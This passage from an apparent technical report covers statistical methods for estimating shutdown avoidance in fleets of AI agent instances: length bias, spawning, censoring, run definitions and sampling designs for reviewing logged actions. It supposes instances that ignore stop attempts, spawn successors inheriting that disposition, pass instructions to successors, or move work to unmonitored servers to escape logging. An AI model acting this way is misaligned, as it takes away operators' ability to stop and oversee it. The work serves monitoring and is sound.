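Unseen differences between instances can also distort comparisons between shutdown procedures. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes a hypothetical trial in which a treatment halves every patient's death rate. Half of the patients have an unknown genetic factor that raises their death rate from 0.1 to 0.5 without treatment, and from 0.05 to 0.25 with it. The treated group's overall death rate starts at half the control group's, but after five units of time it is about 70% of the control group's, because more high-risk patients are still alive in the treated group. The treatment appears to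 wear off, although its effect on each patient is constant. Similarly, if instances differed in ways the operator couldn't see, a new shutdown procedure that doubled every instance's ending rate would seem to work less well on old runs.

### Growing fleets and instances that start others

R compares complete runs, followed from start to finish. In a snapshot of a growing fleet, long runs count for less, and the model shows by how much. If the number of starts grows at a rate of g per hour, there were fewer starts by a factor of e^(−ga) at a time a hours ago. This has the same effect on the snapshot as adding g to every ending rate, so the ratio becomes

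(c + s + g) / (c + s(1 − q) + g).

For a fleet that doubles every week, g is about 0.004 and the ratio falls from 3.6 to 3.0. For one that doubles every day, the ratio is 1.8. A shrinking fleet has a negative g, which raises the ratio. If starts decline by 1% per hour, the ratio is 10, so an operator winding down a service could find an alarming number of avoiding instances even though the instances are no different from last month's.

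The calculation changes more if instances can start other instances. Suppose each avoiding instance starts new avoiding instances at a rate of b per hour and complying instances start none. An avoiding instance launched by the operator and all its descendants then run for a total of 1/(c + s(1 − q) − b) hours on average, as long as b is below the ending rate of 0.014. With b at 0.007, about one new instance every six days, R doubles to 7.1 and the avoiding share of the actions is 6.7%.

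Once b exceeds 0.014, new avoiding instances appear faster than old ones end, so there is no finite ratio. If ordinary instances start at a steady rate, the avoiding share then climbs towards 100% until computing power runs out or someone intervenes. In a growing fleet, this happens only if b exceeds 0.014 + g. Under these conditions, the share measured on one day is a poor guide to the share a month later.

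Spawning changes R and the avoiding share only if new instances inherit the disposition to avoid shutdown, through something like a prompt or memory file passed from one instance to the next. If each new instance starts with a clean context and the same 1% chance of being an avoiding instance, spawning adds runs but leaves both unchanged.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem. Agents with rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, the whole final population descended from one founding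 agent in 8 of 10 repetitions.

The study also had a control condition, in which two agents disappeared at random each round and their replacements had randomly chosen parents. No single founder took over, but the largest family still grew from 5% of the population, the share each founder started with, to 32% on average. So an operator who finds that a third of a fleet descends from one instance can't conclude that this instance had any trait that helped it spread.

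Inheritance doesn't have to lead to a takeover either. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users tended to copy the AI model and general instructions of more successful peers, and each of the two had a 0.25% chance of being replaced at random. The population kept fluctuating around a typical mix of types and never settled on one. In the theoretical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the mix of AI types takes time to respond when conditions change, so what an observer sees soon after a change may be quite different from what selection eventually favours.

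Researchers disagree more broadly about whether AI systems will evolve in a Darwinian sense. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, question the argument that natural selection will give AI systems a drive for self-preservation. Boudry has also replied that Müller and colleagues overstate how close a dangerous regime is, and they answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) by appealing to the precautionary principle. This dispute matters for the spawning case but has little bearing on the table of survivors, which requires only that instances differ and that some end sooner, whether or not any reproduce.

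Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. Comparing b with the ending rate seems a reasonable way to set one, since an operator who logs which instance started which can estimate both.

Spawning also makes it unclear what counts as a shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal entity, the A-corp, that consists of many AI instances managing its assets together. Replacing any or all of the instances need not stop the group from achieving its goals, as long as the A-corp survives. An instance in such a group could leave instructions for a successor and then stop promptly when told to. None of the runs would be unusually long, so an evaluator who looked only at run lengths would miss the avoidance. In that case it makes more sense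 to treat the whole chain of instances as the unit.

### What differs between copies of one model?

All instances of an AI model normally share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. Since copies would seem to have the same disposition, the assumption that 1% of them avoid shutdown and 99% don't needs an explanation.

Instances of the same model respond in the same way to the same input, apart from randomness in text generation, but they receive different inputs. Pilgrim and colleagues found large differences from prompts alone. When their market charged for tokens, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and when it fined agents for wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 94%. In the control condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but rewriting the prompts may itself favour accuracy to some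 degree. The surviving prompts in the token market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

Pilgrim and colleagues show that instances with identical weights can differ enough for selection to change a population a great deal. They also found that selection on one trait can change another. Nobody in the token market rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across agents, so reducing token use also reduced accuracy. Operators who keep copying the prompts of their most persistent agents could conceivably get more shutdown avoidance in the same way, although the agents in this experiment didn't know that they could be removed, and none of them avoided a shutdown.

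An instance's task can also affect whether it avoids shutdown, because an instance halfway through moving a database has a reason to continue that an instance summarising an email lacks. Memory can have an effect too, if an instance keeps notes about earlier attempts to stop it.

The role of chance is harder to determine. In a rough parallel, *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* reports that even genetically identical laboratory animals in controlled conditions fall into subpopulations that age differently. AI agents also varied despite identical initial conditions in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where they gathered energy in a simulated world and could reproduce once they had enough. Some reproduced near the minimum of 150 units, while others built up much larger reserves. Their surroundings presumably diverged as the simulation went on,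 so chance can't explain all of this variation.

Run lengths depend on whether a chance difference between instances lasts. Suppose that every instance has the same 0.9% chance of carrying on at each stop attempt, independently of earlier attempts. All runs then have practically the same ending rate as a complying run, the mean length is 20.1 hours, and nothing about the instance can be inferred from a run's age. But a test with one stop attempt per fresh run would still give 0.9%, exactly as in the main example.

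A second stop attempt would distinguish these two fleets. Among instances that ignored the first attempt, 0.9% would ignore the second if avoidance is random each time, and 90% would if it is a lasting trait. A chance event can also create a lasting trait, because a model reads its own earlier output. If an instance happens to write early on that it must finish the job whatever happens, that sentence may stay in its context and influence everything it does later.

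So the objection about shared weights changes what p means, but doesn't refute the calculation. The value p is the share of runs in which the prompt, task, memory and early chance events combine to produce a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown. That share depends on the deployment as much as on the model, so it could be very different for two customers using the same weights.

### Selection, change or the job itself

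An operator may find that bad actions make up a larger share of instances' actions at 100 hours than at the start. Selection alone can cause such an increase. In the example with rates of 2% and 0.1%, the fleet's rate rises from 0.119% to 0.61% only because complying instances drop out. But the increase the operator sees could also occur because instances change during their runs, or because the jobs that take longer also offer more opportunities for bad actions.

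We can't tell from run lengths which of these explanations is right. If 1% of the runs were monitoring jobs with an ending rate of 0.014, because they seldom finish and operators seldom try to stop them, the number of runs still going at each age would match the table even if no instance avoided shutdown. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* describes the same ambiguity in data with one ending per individual, where a shrinking difference between two groups can come from selection or from a real change.

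The early actions of long runs can show how much of the increase in the rate comes from selection and how much from change within a run. Vaupel and Missov give a formula, which they credit to Rebke and colleagues (2010), that splits the difference in any average characteristic between two ages into change among the survivors and change in who the survivors are. If the runs that reached 100 hours already had a rate of 0.61% in their first hours, the whole increase comes from selection. If they started at 0.119% like the other runs, it all comes from change during the run. If they started at 0.3%, selection accounts for 0.18 percentage points and change for 0.31.

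This split still can't show whether a difference comes from the instances or from their jobs. There is some evidence that oversight varies with the job. Anthropic estimates that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If complex jobs also take longer, instances in long runs would have less supervision whatever their disposition. Experiments on shutdown avoidance have a related weakness, since *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that they can't yet distinguish self-preservation from behaviour that the scenario's design triggers.

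Repeating jobs would help here, with prompts and memory files assigned to them at random. The possible results would point in different directions:

| Explanation | Early actions of runs that later become long | Repeated runs of the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between instances | Already worse than average | Some run long and behave worse, others don't |
| Change within a run | No worse than average | All get worse with age |
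| The job causes both | Already worse than average | All are similar, and the differences are between jobs |

Real fleets will probably show a mixture. An avoiding instance's early actions may also look harmless, because its disposition doesn't show until someone tries to stop it. An operator could get around this by saving a copy of each run after its first hour, waiting to see which runs become long, and then testing the saved copies by trying to stop them.

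This requires logs that contain more than start and end times. For each stop attempt, the operator needs to record when it happened, whether the instance obeyed, and what eventually ended the run. The operator could then estimate c, s and q directly. Without these records, the operator can't tell whether an old run is avoiding shutdown or nobody has tried to stop it.

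## Measuring how long deployed instances run

An operator needs the distribution of run lengths to work out how much of a fleet's activity comes from long runs. Most logs list requests, sessions or files, so someone has to decide which entries belong to the same run.

### What counts as one run

An instance has its own context and memory, so a run should last as long as these do. If a user closes a session and resumes it two days later with the context intact, that is still one run. A run also continues through *compaction*, where software replaces a nearly full context with a summary so the instance can keep working. A sub-agent, which another instance starts to do part of a job, has its own context, so it has its own run.

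Restarts are harder to classify. An instance that begins with an empty context but reads its predecessor's notes is a new instance, yet it may inherit its predecessor's disposition. If operators log which earlier runs started or passed information to each run, they can calculate the length of each run and of each chain of linked runs.

Studies differ in what they count as one run. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub. These belong to only 363,624 tasks, because each follow-up request starts a new session in a fresh sandbox. The average is about 46 tool calls per session but 78 per task. *AgentLogs* notes that other studies use "session" to mean what it calls a task. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 283 sessions spread over 1,457 log files, so counting files would have given about five times as many runs.

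Grouping logs by issue can also merge separate attempts into one long run. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports that developers often assign the same issue to the agent several times to explore different solutions.

Splitting a long run into shorter sessions hides the tail of the distribution. In the fleet of 100 runs, the run containing a randomly chosen action had 500 actions on average. If the logging software cuts the 990-action run into 33 sessions of 30 actions, the session containing a randomly chosen action has only 20 actions on average, and no session looks unusual.

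The unit of measurement makes a similar difference in real data. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published, in *TraceLab*, logs of 43 developers' everyday use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The 99th percentile was 1,438 tool calls when calls were grouped by session and 113 when the same calls were grouped by user request.

Logs from serving systems are risky to use for measuring how long instances run, because the engineers who design these systems have good reasons to use short units. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) group requests into "episodes" to decide how long to keep an instance's context in memory. A new episode starts after compaction or a long pause (300 seconds in one example). In the TraceLab data, 9.7% of sessions went through compaction, 3.7 times each on average. Cutting at every compaction would split those sessions,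 presumably among the longest, into an average of nearly five pieces.

Pauses also affect how long a run seems to last. Zhu and colleagues' sessions had a mean length of 8.2 hours from start to finish, but 92% of that was spent waiting for a human. Capping each wait at one hour reduces the mean to 1.8 hours, and the model and its tools were busy for only about 40 minutes on average. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also reports that sessions in three deployed applications were idle for far longer than they were working. Measuring length in actions instead of hours avoids this problem. An operator who needs durations should decide whether to include idle time based on the question being asked. If nobody tries to stop idle sessions, the stop rate *s* should be a rate per hour of active time.

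Sometimes the information needed to link requests is missing. Anthropic can't reliably link requests to its public API into sessions, and it calls for research into ways to do this while preserving privacy. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) leaves more than a quarter of the 104 million calls from a Microsoft chat product out of its session analysis because those calls had no valid session identifier.

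*SMetric* (2026) reconstructs sessions from requests that lack session identifiers. One possible method is to match requests whose contexts begin identically, since each new request usually repeats the conversation so far. But compaction rewrites the context, so this method would tend to break up the longest runs.

### Following new runs or taking a snapshot

An operator can follow what statisticians call a *cohort*, here every run that starts in a given week. Each run then counts once, whatever its length, but few of the runs are long and the operator has to wait for those to end. The operator can find long runs much faster with a *snapshot* of all runs in progress at one moment, because a snapshot is length-biased. In the earlier example, avoiding runs make up 1% of starts and 3.5% of running time, so 1,000 runs from a cohort would include about 10 of them. If runs start at a steady rate,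 1,000 from a snapshot would include about 35.

Most logs cover a window of time. Gill and Keiding (2010), in *Product-limit estimators of the gap time distribution of a renewal process*, distinguish four kinds of record in a window: runs that start and end inside it, start inside and end after it, start before and end inside it, or span all of it. If runs start at a steady rate, the expected number that overlap the window is the start rate multiplied by the sum of the window's length and the mean run length. A run's chance of appearing is therefore proportional to the window's length plus the run's length.

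A one-minute run and a ten-minute run are almost equally likely to appear in a 24-hour window, but a ten-day run is 11 times as likely to appear as a very short one. Length barely affects the chance of inclusion for short runs, as in a cohort, but for very long runs the chance is nearly proportional to length, as in a snapshot.

Published session lengths depend on how sessions were sampled and how long they were observed. Arya and colleagues selected sessions of a coding agent on 30 June 2026 and kept their complete histories, which span 34 days. If they chose from sessions active that day, long sessions are overrepresented in the sample. The *SMetric* traces cover only two hours, so they can't contain a complete run longer than that. Arya and colleagues also studied an eight-day trace of a research agent, in which the longest pause within a session was 7.9 days. That is nearly the length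 of the trace, so some users may well have come back after longer pauses.

### Runs that haven't finished

A run is *censored* if observation stopped before it ended, so we know only that it lasted at least a certain time. Dropping censored runs biases the measured lengths downward, because long runs are more likely to be unfinished when the log ends. Treating the end of the log as the end of the run also biases them downward.

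The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each unfinished run up to the age at which the operator stopped observing it. Suppose ten runs start at different times. Four end after 1 hour, one after 3 hours and one after 6 hours. The other four are still running when the log stops, at ages of 2, 4, 8 and 12 hours.

| Hours since start | Runs observed up to this age | Runs that end | Fraction that continue | Estimated share still going |
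|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6/10 | 60% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% × 4/5 = 48% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 48% × 2/3 = 32% |

The run last seen at 2 hours is one of the ten in the first row and then drops out, so only five runs remain at 3 hours. The estimate multiplies the fractions together, and each fraction uses only runs still under observation at that age.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 32% of runs last more than 6 hours. The area under its curve gives a mean of about 5.6 hours if every run is cut off at 12 hours. Using only the six finished runs would give a mean of 2.2 hours and no runs longer than 6 hours. The data can't show what happens after 12 hours, so estimating the mean without the cutoff requires a further assumption. If the ending rate is constant, for example, the mean is the total observed time divided by the number of endings, which is 39/6 = 6.5 hours.

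To estimate the rate *c* at which runs finish by themselves, an operator can treat successful stops as censoring too, because a stop hides when the run would have finished. This works if operators don't choose which runs to stop based on how much work is left.

The method assumes that runs that drop out of view will last as much longer, on average, as other runs of the same age. This assumption fails if an instance's behaviour causes its log to end. An instance that avoided shutdown by moving its work to an unmonitored server would look like an ordinary unfinished run, and the estimate would be calculated as if it had the average remaining lifetime for its age. This is another reason for operators to record how each run ended.

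### Undoing the length bias of a snapshot

Suppose an operator takes a snapshot, follows every run in it to the end and knows when each one started. The full lengths then follow the length-biased density, x f(x) / E[X]. Averaging 1/x over this density cancels the x:

snapshot mean of 1/X = ∫ (1/x) · x f(x) / E[X] dx = 1 / E[X].

The ordinary mean length E[X] is therefore the reciprocal of the snapshot mean of 1/X. If half of all runs last 1 hour and half last 9 hours, the ordinary mean is 5 hours. A snapshot contains nine long runs for every short one, so the average length in it is 8.2 hours. But the snapshot mean of 1/X is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and its reciprocal is 5 hours, the ordinary mean.

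The *Cox–Vardi estimator* extends this to the whole distribution by weighting each run in the snapshot by 1 divided by its length. The estimated share of runs that last at most t hours is the combined weight of such runs in the snapshot divided by the total weight of all runs in it. In the example, the nine long runs have a combined weight of 1, as does the single short run, so the estimate recovers the even split between long and short runs.

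Very short runs can distort this estimate. If the snapshot of ten runs had included an eleventh that lasted one minute, that run would have a weight of 60, and the estimated mean would drop from 5 hours to about 11 minutes. As Gill and Keiding explain, the standard guarantee of convergence requires the mean of 1/X among all runs to be finite. It seems safer to measure short runs with a cohort and use the snapshot for long ones.

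The Cox–Vardi estimator in this form also works only if every run finishes and runs start at a steady rate. Gill and Keiding discuss a simpler alternative, which applies the Kaplan–Meier method but counts each run only from the age it had reached at the snapshot, because a run found at 30 hours provides no evidence about how many runs end before 30 hours. This version uses the data less efficiently but can handle unfinished runs. It should also work in a growing fleet if newer runs last as long as older ones did.

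An operator who only wants to know about the fleet's activity can skip these corrections if instances act at similar speeds, because a snapshot already weights runs by duration.

### What Claude Code's turn lengths show

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

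Suppose turn lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile of a bell curve lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(60) / 3.09 ≈ 1.32. Length bias multiplies the median of a lognormal by e^(1.32²), or about 5.8. The median length of a turn in progress at a random moment would then be about 4.3 minutes, and the longest 0.1% of turns would account for about 3.9% of all running time.

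However, two percentiles can't determine the shape of a tail, and newer data show how much this matters. Zhu and colleagues measured the time from a user's request to the final answer, which is roughly comparable to a turn. The median was 38 seconds, the 99th percentile 43.9 minutes and the mean 4.3 minutes. A lognormal curve through the median and the 99th percentile gives a 90th percentile of 6.6 minutes, close to the observed 6.4, but a mean of only 3.3 minutes. If the curve is right for the shorter requests, the longest 1% must average more than three hours, about twice what the curve predicts, and account for nearly half of the total time.

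A turn is also only part of a run. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns. Each prompt leads to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. But both of Anthropic's studies measure interactive use of Claude Code, and according to the later one, the non-interactive use it leaves out is a substantial share of activity. Unwatched runs may be the longest, and they matter a great deal for shutdown avoidance.

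Using METR's time horizons as run lengths would also be a mistake. Anthropic points out that they measure how long a task would take a human, while its own figures measure how long Claude works.

### When the average keeps rising

If run lengths X follow a *Pareto distribution*, the share of runs longer than x is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean E[X] is finite if α > 1, but E[X²] is finite only if α > 2. The length-biased mean is E[X²] / E[X], so it is infinite when 1 < α ≤ 2, even though the ordinary mean is finite.

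The estimate from any actual log is still finite, but it tends to rise as the log grows. For α between 1 and 2, the longest of n runs grows roughly as n^(1/α), and the sum of the squared lengths grows as n^(2/α) because the longest runs dominate it. The total length grows only as n, so the estimate, which is the ratio of these two sums, grows as n^(2/α − 1).

A Pareto curve can pass through the same two Claude Code figures as the lognormal. Its exponent would be about 1.52, and the longest 0.1% of turns would hold 9.5% of the running time instead of 3.9%. The lognormal gives a length-biased mean of about 10 minutes, while for the Pareto curve it is infinite, and a log 1,000 times as large would typically give an estimate about nine times as high. (This Pareto curve allows no turns shorter than 28 seconds, so it can't be right for the short ones.)

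Whole sessions can be very uneven without having such an extreme tail. Zheng and colleagues analysed 948,400 sessions from a large agent platform over two weeks. The median session made only two requests to a model, but the top 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests, so a randomly chosen request is more likely than not to come from one of them. About 80% of the top group's requests came from sessions in which users had started every task, so long sessions didn't generally mean that an agent was working unattended.

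Between the 95th percentile (76 requests) and the 99th (250), requests per session fall off like a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.35. If this continued, the longest 1% of sessions would average about 960 requests. But the published totals imply that the longest 5% average 138 requests, and each has at least 76, so the longest 1% can average at most about 390. Extending the Pareto curve would therefore have greatly overstated the tail, whereas the lognormal curve understated it in the TraceLab data. The two-week window may have cut some sessions short, or the platform may limit their length.

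An operator can check for this problem by recalculating the length-biased mean with one week of logs, then a month, then several months. If the mean keeps rising, it is better to report the share of actions from runs above a few fixed lengths and list the longest runs individually. A hard time limit makes the mean finite, but with a tail this heavy, its value will depend mostly on where the operator sets the limit.

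## Sampling and weighting so that the result reflects the actions taken

Judging whether each action was bad takes a reviewer's time or a model's computing power, so evaluators will often check only a sample of the logs. They can give long runs their proper weight either when they draw the sample or afterwards, by correcting for length.

The general correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which dates to Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). A run that had probability π of entering the sample counts as 1/π runs, so a run with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* proves that the weighted total is unbiased if every run had some chance of selection.

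If B is the number of bad actions in a sampled run and N its total number of actions, the *ratio form* of the estimate is

action-weighted rate ≈ Σ(B/π) / Σ(N/π).

The numerator estimates how many bad actions the whole fleet took, and the denominator estimates how many actions it took in total. If the total is known from the logs, an evaluator could divide by that figure instead, but the ratio of estimates is often more stable.

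### Sampling runs equally

The simplest design is to list all runs, draw some at random and check every action in them. Every run has the same π, which cancels, so the estimate is ΣB/ΣN. This equals the average of each run's share of bad actions, weighted by run length.

The fleet of 990 short and 10 long runs shows the weakness of this design. A random sample of 100 runs has a 35% chance of containing no long run, and the estimate will then be around 0.1%. With one long run (a 39% chance), it will be around 1.37%, the true value. With two (a 19% chance), it will be around 1.63%. Dividing instead by the known total of 29,900 actions would give 0.03% with no long run and 2.7% with two, so the ratio form is much better here.

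The *effective sample size* measures how much precision the weighting costs. If w is the weight of each run, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying all weights by the same constant doesn't change the result, so the weights can simply be run lengths. For 1,000 equally sampled runs with the fleet's mix of lengths, the calculation is

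29,900² / (990 × 10² + 10 × 2,000²) ≈ 22.

By this measure, 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 22 runs drawn in proportion to length. That ratio, 2.2%, equals the ordinary mean length (29.9 actions) divided by the length-biased mean (1,341 actions). When the tail is so heavy that the length-biased mean keeps rising as the sample grows, the ratio keeps falling.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Its derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that an observation's squared distance from the true average is unrelated to its weight. In the fleet the two are related, because the long runs' rate of 2% is closer to the overall 1.37% than the short runs' 0.1% is. Calculating the two variances directly gives an effective sample size of about 53, so the formula is too pessimistic here. It could have been too optimistic if the long runs had been further from the average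 than the short ones. Elvira, Martino and Robert conclude in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that the formula depends on so many assumptions that it is hard to call it even a reasonable approximation. It is still a useful warning sign, but evaluators should also state how many long runs they checked, which is ten in this example.

### Sampling runs in proportion to length

Hansen and Hurwitz showed in 1943 that it can pay to select units with probability proportional to their size. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, analyse a simple procedure for doing this. To draw 10 runs from the fleet, an evaluator would:

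1. Put the 1,000 runs in random order and number their actions consecutively from 1 to 29,900.
2. Divide 29,900 by 10 to get a step of 2,990, and pick a random starting number from 1 to 2,990.
3. Take the run that contains the action with this number, then the run 2,990 actions further on, and so on.

Each long run has a 67% chance of selection and each short run a 0.33% chance, so the sample will contain about seven long runs and three short ones. Since π is proportional to N, the weights cancel the lengths, and the estimate is the unweighted average of B/N over the sampled runs. Averaging B/N over runs sampled with equal probability can be badly wrong when a bad action ends the run, but the average is correct here because very short runs are rarely selected.

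If a run is longer than the step, the procedure can select it more than once. With 100 selections, the step would be 299, and the procedure would select every long run six or seven times. In that case, it is better to check all ten long runs and sample the short ones separately.

This design gives much more precision per run, but the selected runs have 1,341 actions on average, so the evaluator can save work by checking only 10 randomly chosen actions in each. A long run is 200 times as likely to be selected as a short one, but each of its actions is then 1/200 as likely to be checked, so every action in the fleet has the same overall chance of being checked. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for choosing the selection probabilities that minimise the error at a fixed cost.

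*Unequal probability sampling* warns that the best selection probabilities for estimating one quantity may be poor for estimating another. For example, a sample drawn to measure bad actions may contain too few short runs for us to learn much about the typical customer's job.

### Sampling actions from the logs

An evaluator with a complete list of actions can draw from it at random. Each action is equally likely to be drawn, so the fraction of bad actions in the sample is an estimate of the fraction in the full list. A sample of 1,000 actions from the fleet would contain about 14 bad ones, with a standard error of 0.37 percentage points if the actions are independent.

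If the logs include the number of actions in each run, an evaluator can also estimate the run-average rate from the same sample by weighting each action by 1/N, where N is the number of actions in its run. This weight corrects for the fact that a run with N actions had N chances to be sampled. The effective sample size for this estimate would be about 338, nearly all of it from the short runs.

A harmful action may look harmless when sampled out of context. Where logs allow it, reviewers should see what happened earlier in the run but score only the sampled action.

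### Sampling more heavily from long runs

An evaluator can also divide runs into *strata*, or length bands, and sample actions from each band separately. To get the estimate, the evaluator multiplies each band's rate by its share of all actions and adds up the results. This weighting lets the evaluator sample extra actions from the long band without biasing the estimate.

*Neyman allocation* divides a fixed sample among the bands to minimise the error. Each band's share is proportional to A × S, where A is the number of actions in the band and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate r, S is √(r(1 − r)).

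| Band | Actions (A) | Rate | S | A × S | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 9,900 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 313 | 10% |
| Long runs | 20,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 2,800 | 90% |

With 1,000 sampled actions, this division gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. The error is 0.37 points if the sample is divided in proportion to each band's share of actions, and 0.42 if each band gets half. Proportional division would need about 1,240 actions to reach 0.33. If actions in long runs cost more to judge, the evaluator should divide each band's A × S by the square root of its cost per action. If they cost four times as much, the long band's share of the sample drops to 82%.

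The evaluator doesn't know S in advance, and a small pilot sample can give a misleading estimate of it. A pilot of 50 actions from the long band has a 36% chance of finding nothing bad. If it finds nothing bad, the estimate of S is zero, and the formula assigns no further actions to the band that matters most. Automatic scores can cause the same problem. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), such scores implied that outcomes in one stratum hardly varied, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 human labels to five, even though it still contributed substantial uncertainty.

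In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) protect against this by adding 0.75 to every stratum's estimated standard deviation. They used a smaller model's answers to predict where a larger model's results would vary, and with 70 labels they reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. But they tested on question-answering benchmarks, and when the outcome is rare, an offset of 0.75 would be much larger than the differences between strata. In the fleet it would put 70% of the sample in the long band, barely more than the 67% from proportional division.

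A fixed minimum per band seems better for rare bad actions. *Say One Thing, Do Another* (2025) samples steps taken by phone-operating agents this way, giving every stratum a minimum and then dividing the rest of the sample proportionally. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an adaptive version of Neyman allocation for when the variances are unknown. An evaluator working in rounds could similarly start with a minimum in each band and adjust the allocation as results come in.

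### Finding one offender is a different problem

Sometimes the evaluator wants to find a particular run, such as the only one in which an instance avoided shutdown, and doesn't need a precise rate. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) studies this problem for airport security. It assumes that there is one offender, that the screeners know each person's probability p of being the offender, and that they recognise the offender on sight. The screeners sample with replacement, so they may check the same person repeatedly.

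If the screeners pick each person with probability q, they need 1/q checks on average to reach that person. If p is each person's probability of being the offender, the expected number of checks to find the offender is Σ(p/q), which is smallest when q is proportional to √p. Someone nine times as likely to be the offender should then get three times as many checks. Press calls this *square-root biased sampling*. Checking people in proportion to p is no better than checking everyone equally, because the screeners keep rechecking the same innocent people with high p.

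Suppose that one of the fleet's 1,000 runs contains shutdown avoidance, and that each run's probability of being that run is proportional to its length. The average number of runs the evaluator has to check is then:

| Search method | Runs checked on average |
|---|---|
| Every run equally likely, with repeats | 1,000 |
| In proportion to length, with repeats | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of length, with repeats | 428 |
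| Longest first, no repeats | 171 |

Press's square-root rule assigns only 12.5% of the checks to long runs, while Neyman allocation assigns them 90% of the sample. The results differ partly because Press's rule is applied here to whole runs and Neyman's to single actions. Both rules involve a square root, in Neyman's case because it uses the standard deviation, which for a rare yes-or-no outcome is close to the square root of the outcome's rate. Neyman's rule therefore samples each action in a long run about 4.4 times as heavily as one in a short run, although the rate per action is 20 times as high. The rules also have different aims, since Press's search stops at the first success and Neyman's rule minimises the error of an average.

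Evaluators who have a full list of runs and a record of which ones they have checked should follow the last row of the table, as Press acknowledges. His rule is more useful when there are too many possibilities to list, which may be true of the scenarios in which an instance could avoid shutdown. He also extends the rule to offenders that a single check can miss. If a check recognises the offender with probability s, q should be proportional to √(p/s), so cases that are harder to recognise get more checks.

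All this assumes that every check takes the same effort. If the effort is proportional to the number of actions, searching the longest runs first has no advantage in this example, and the evaluator will read about 15,600 actions on average in any order. The probabilities also have to be accurate, which Scientific American's *Face Value* says is difficult for airport screening. Accurate probabilities are probably no easier to get for AI agents.

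### Errors and how to spot them

A sample of actions already contains more actions from long runs, so an evaluator who also weights each action by the length of its run counts length twice. This raises the estimate for the fleet from 1.37% to 2.0%. The evaluator can catch the error by using the same weights to estimate a known quantity, such as the share of actions that come from long runs. Here the weighted estimate of that share would be 99.8%, but the share in the logs is 67%.

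A single long run can decide the result. Suppose that 300 of the fleet's 410 bad actions came from one run. Without it, the rate would be 0.39% instead of 1.37%. Recalculating the rate with each run left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one of them. An ordinary run can have the same effect if its weight is large. Liu and colleagues found that weighting individual test items by inverse probability did no better than uniform sampling, because the larger model was uncertain on some items that the smaller model had marked as low priority. These items were rarely selected, and when they were, their weights dominated the estimate.

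Treating actions from the same run as independent overstates how much information the sample provides. If the evaluator samples 90 actions from each of the ten long runs, and the correlation between actions in the same run is 0.05, the 900 actions provide as much information as 900 / (1 + 89 × 0.05) ≈ 165 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same test item can be more than three times the usual ones. A standard error three times as large means that the effective sample size is a ninth of the number of observations.

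Runs can also affect each other, as they did in the AISI incident, so the evaluator should treat such linked runs as one group. If every instance could communicate with the others, the evaluation may provide only one independent observation, however many runs the logs contain.

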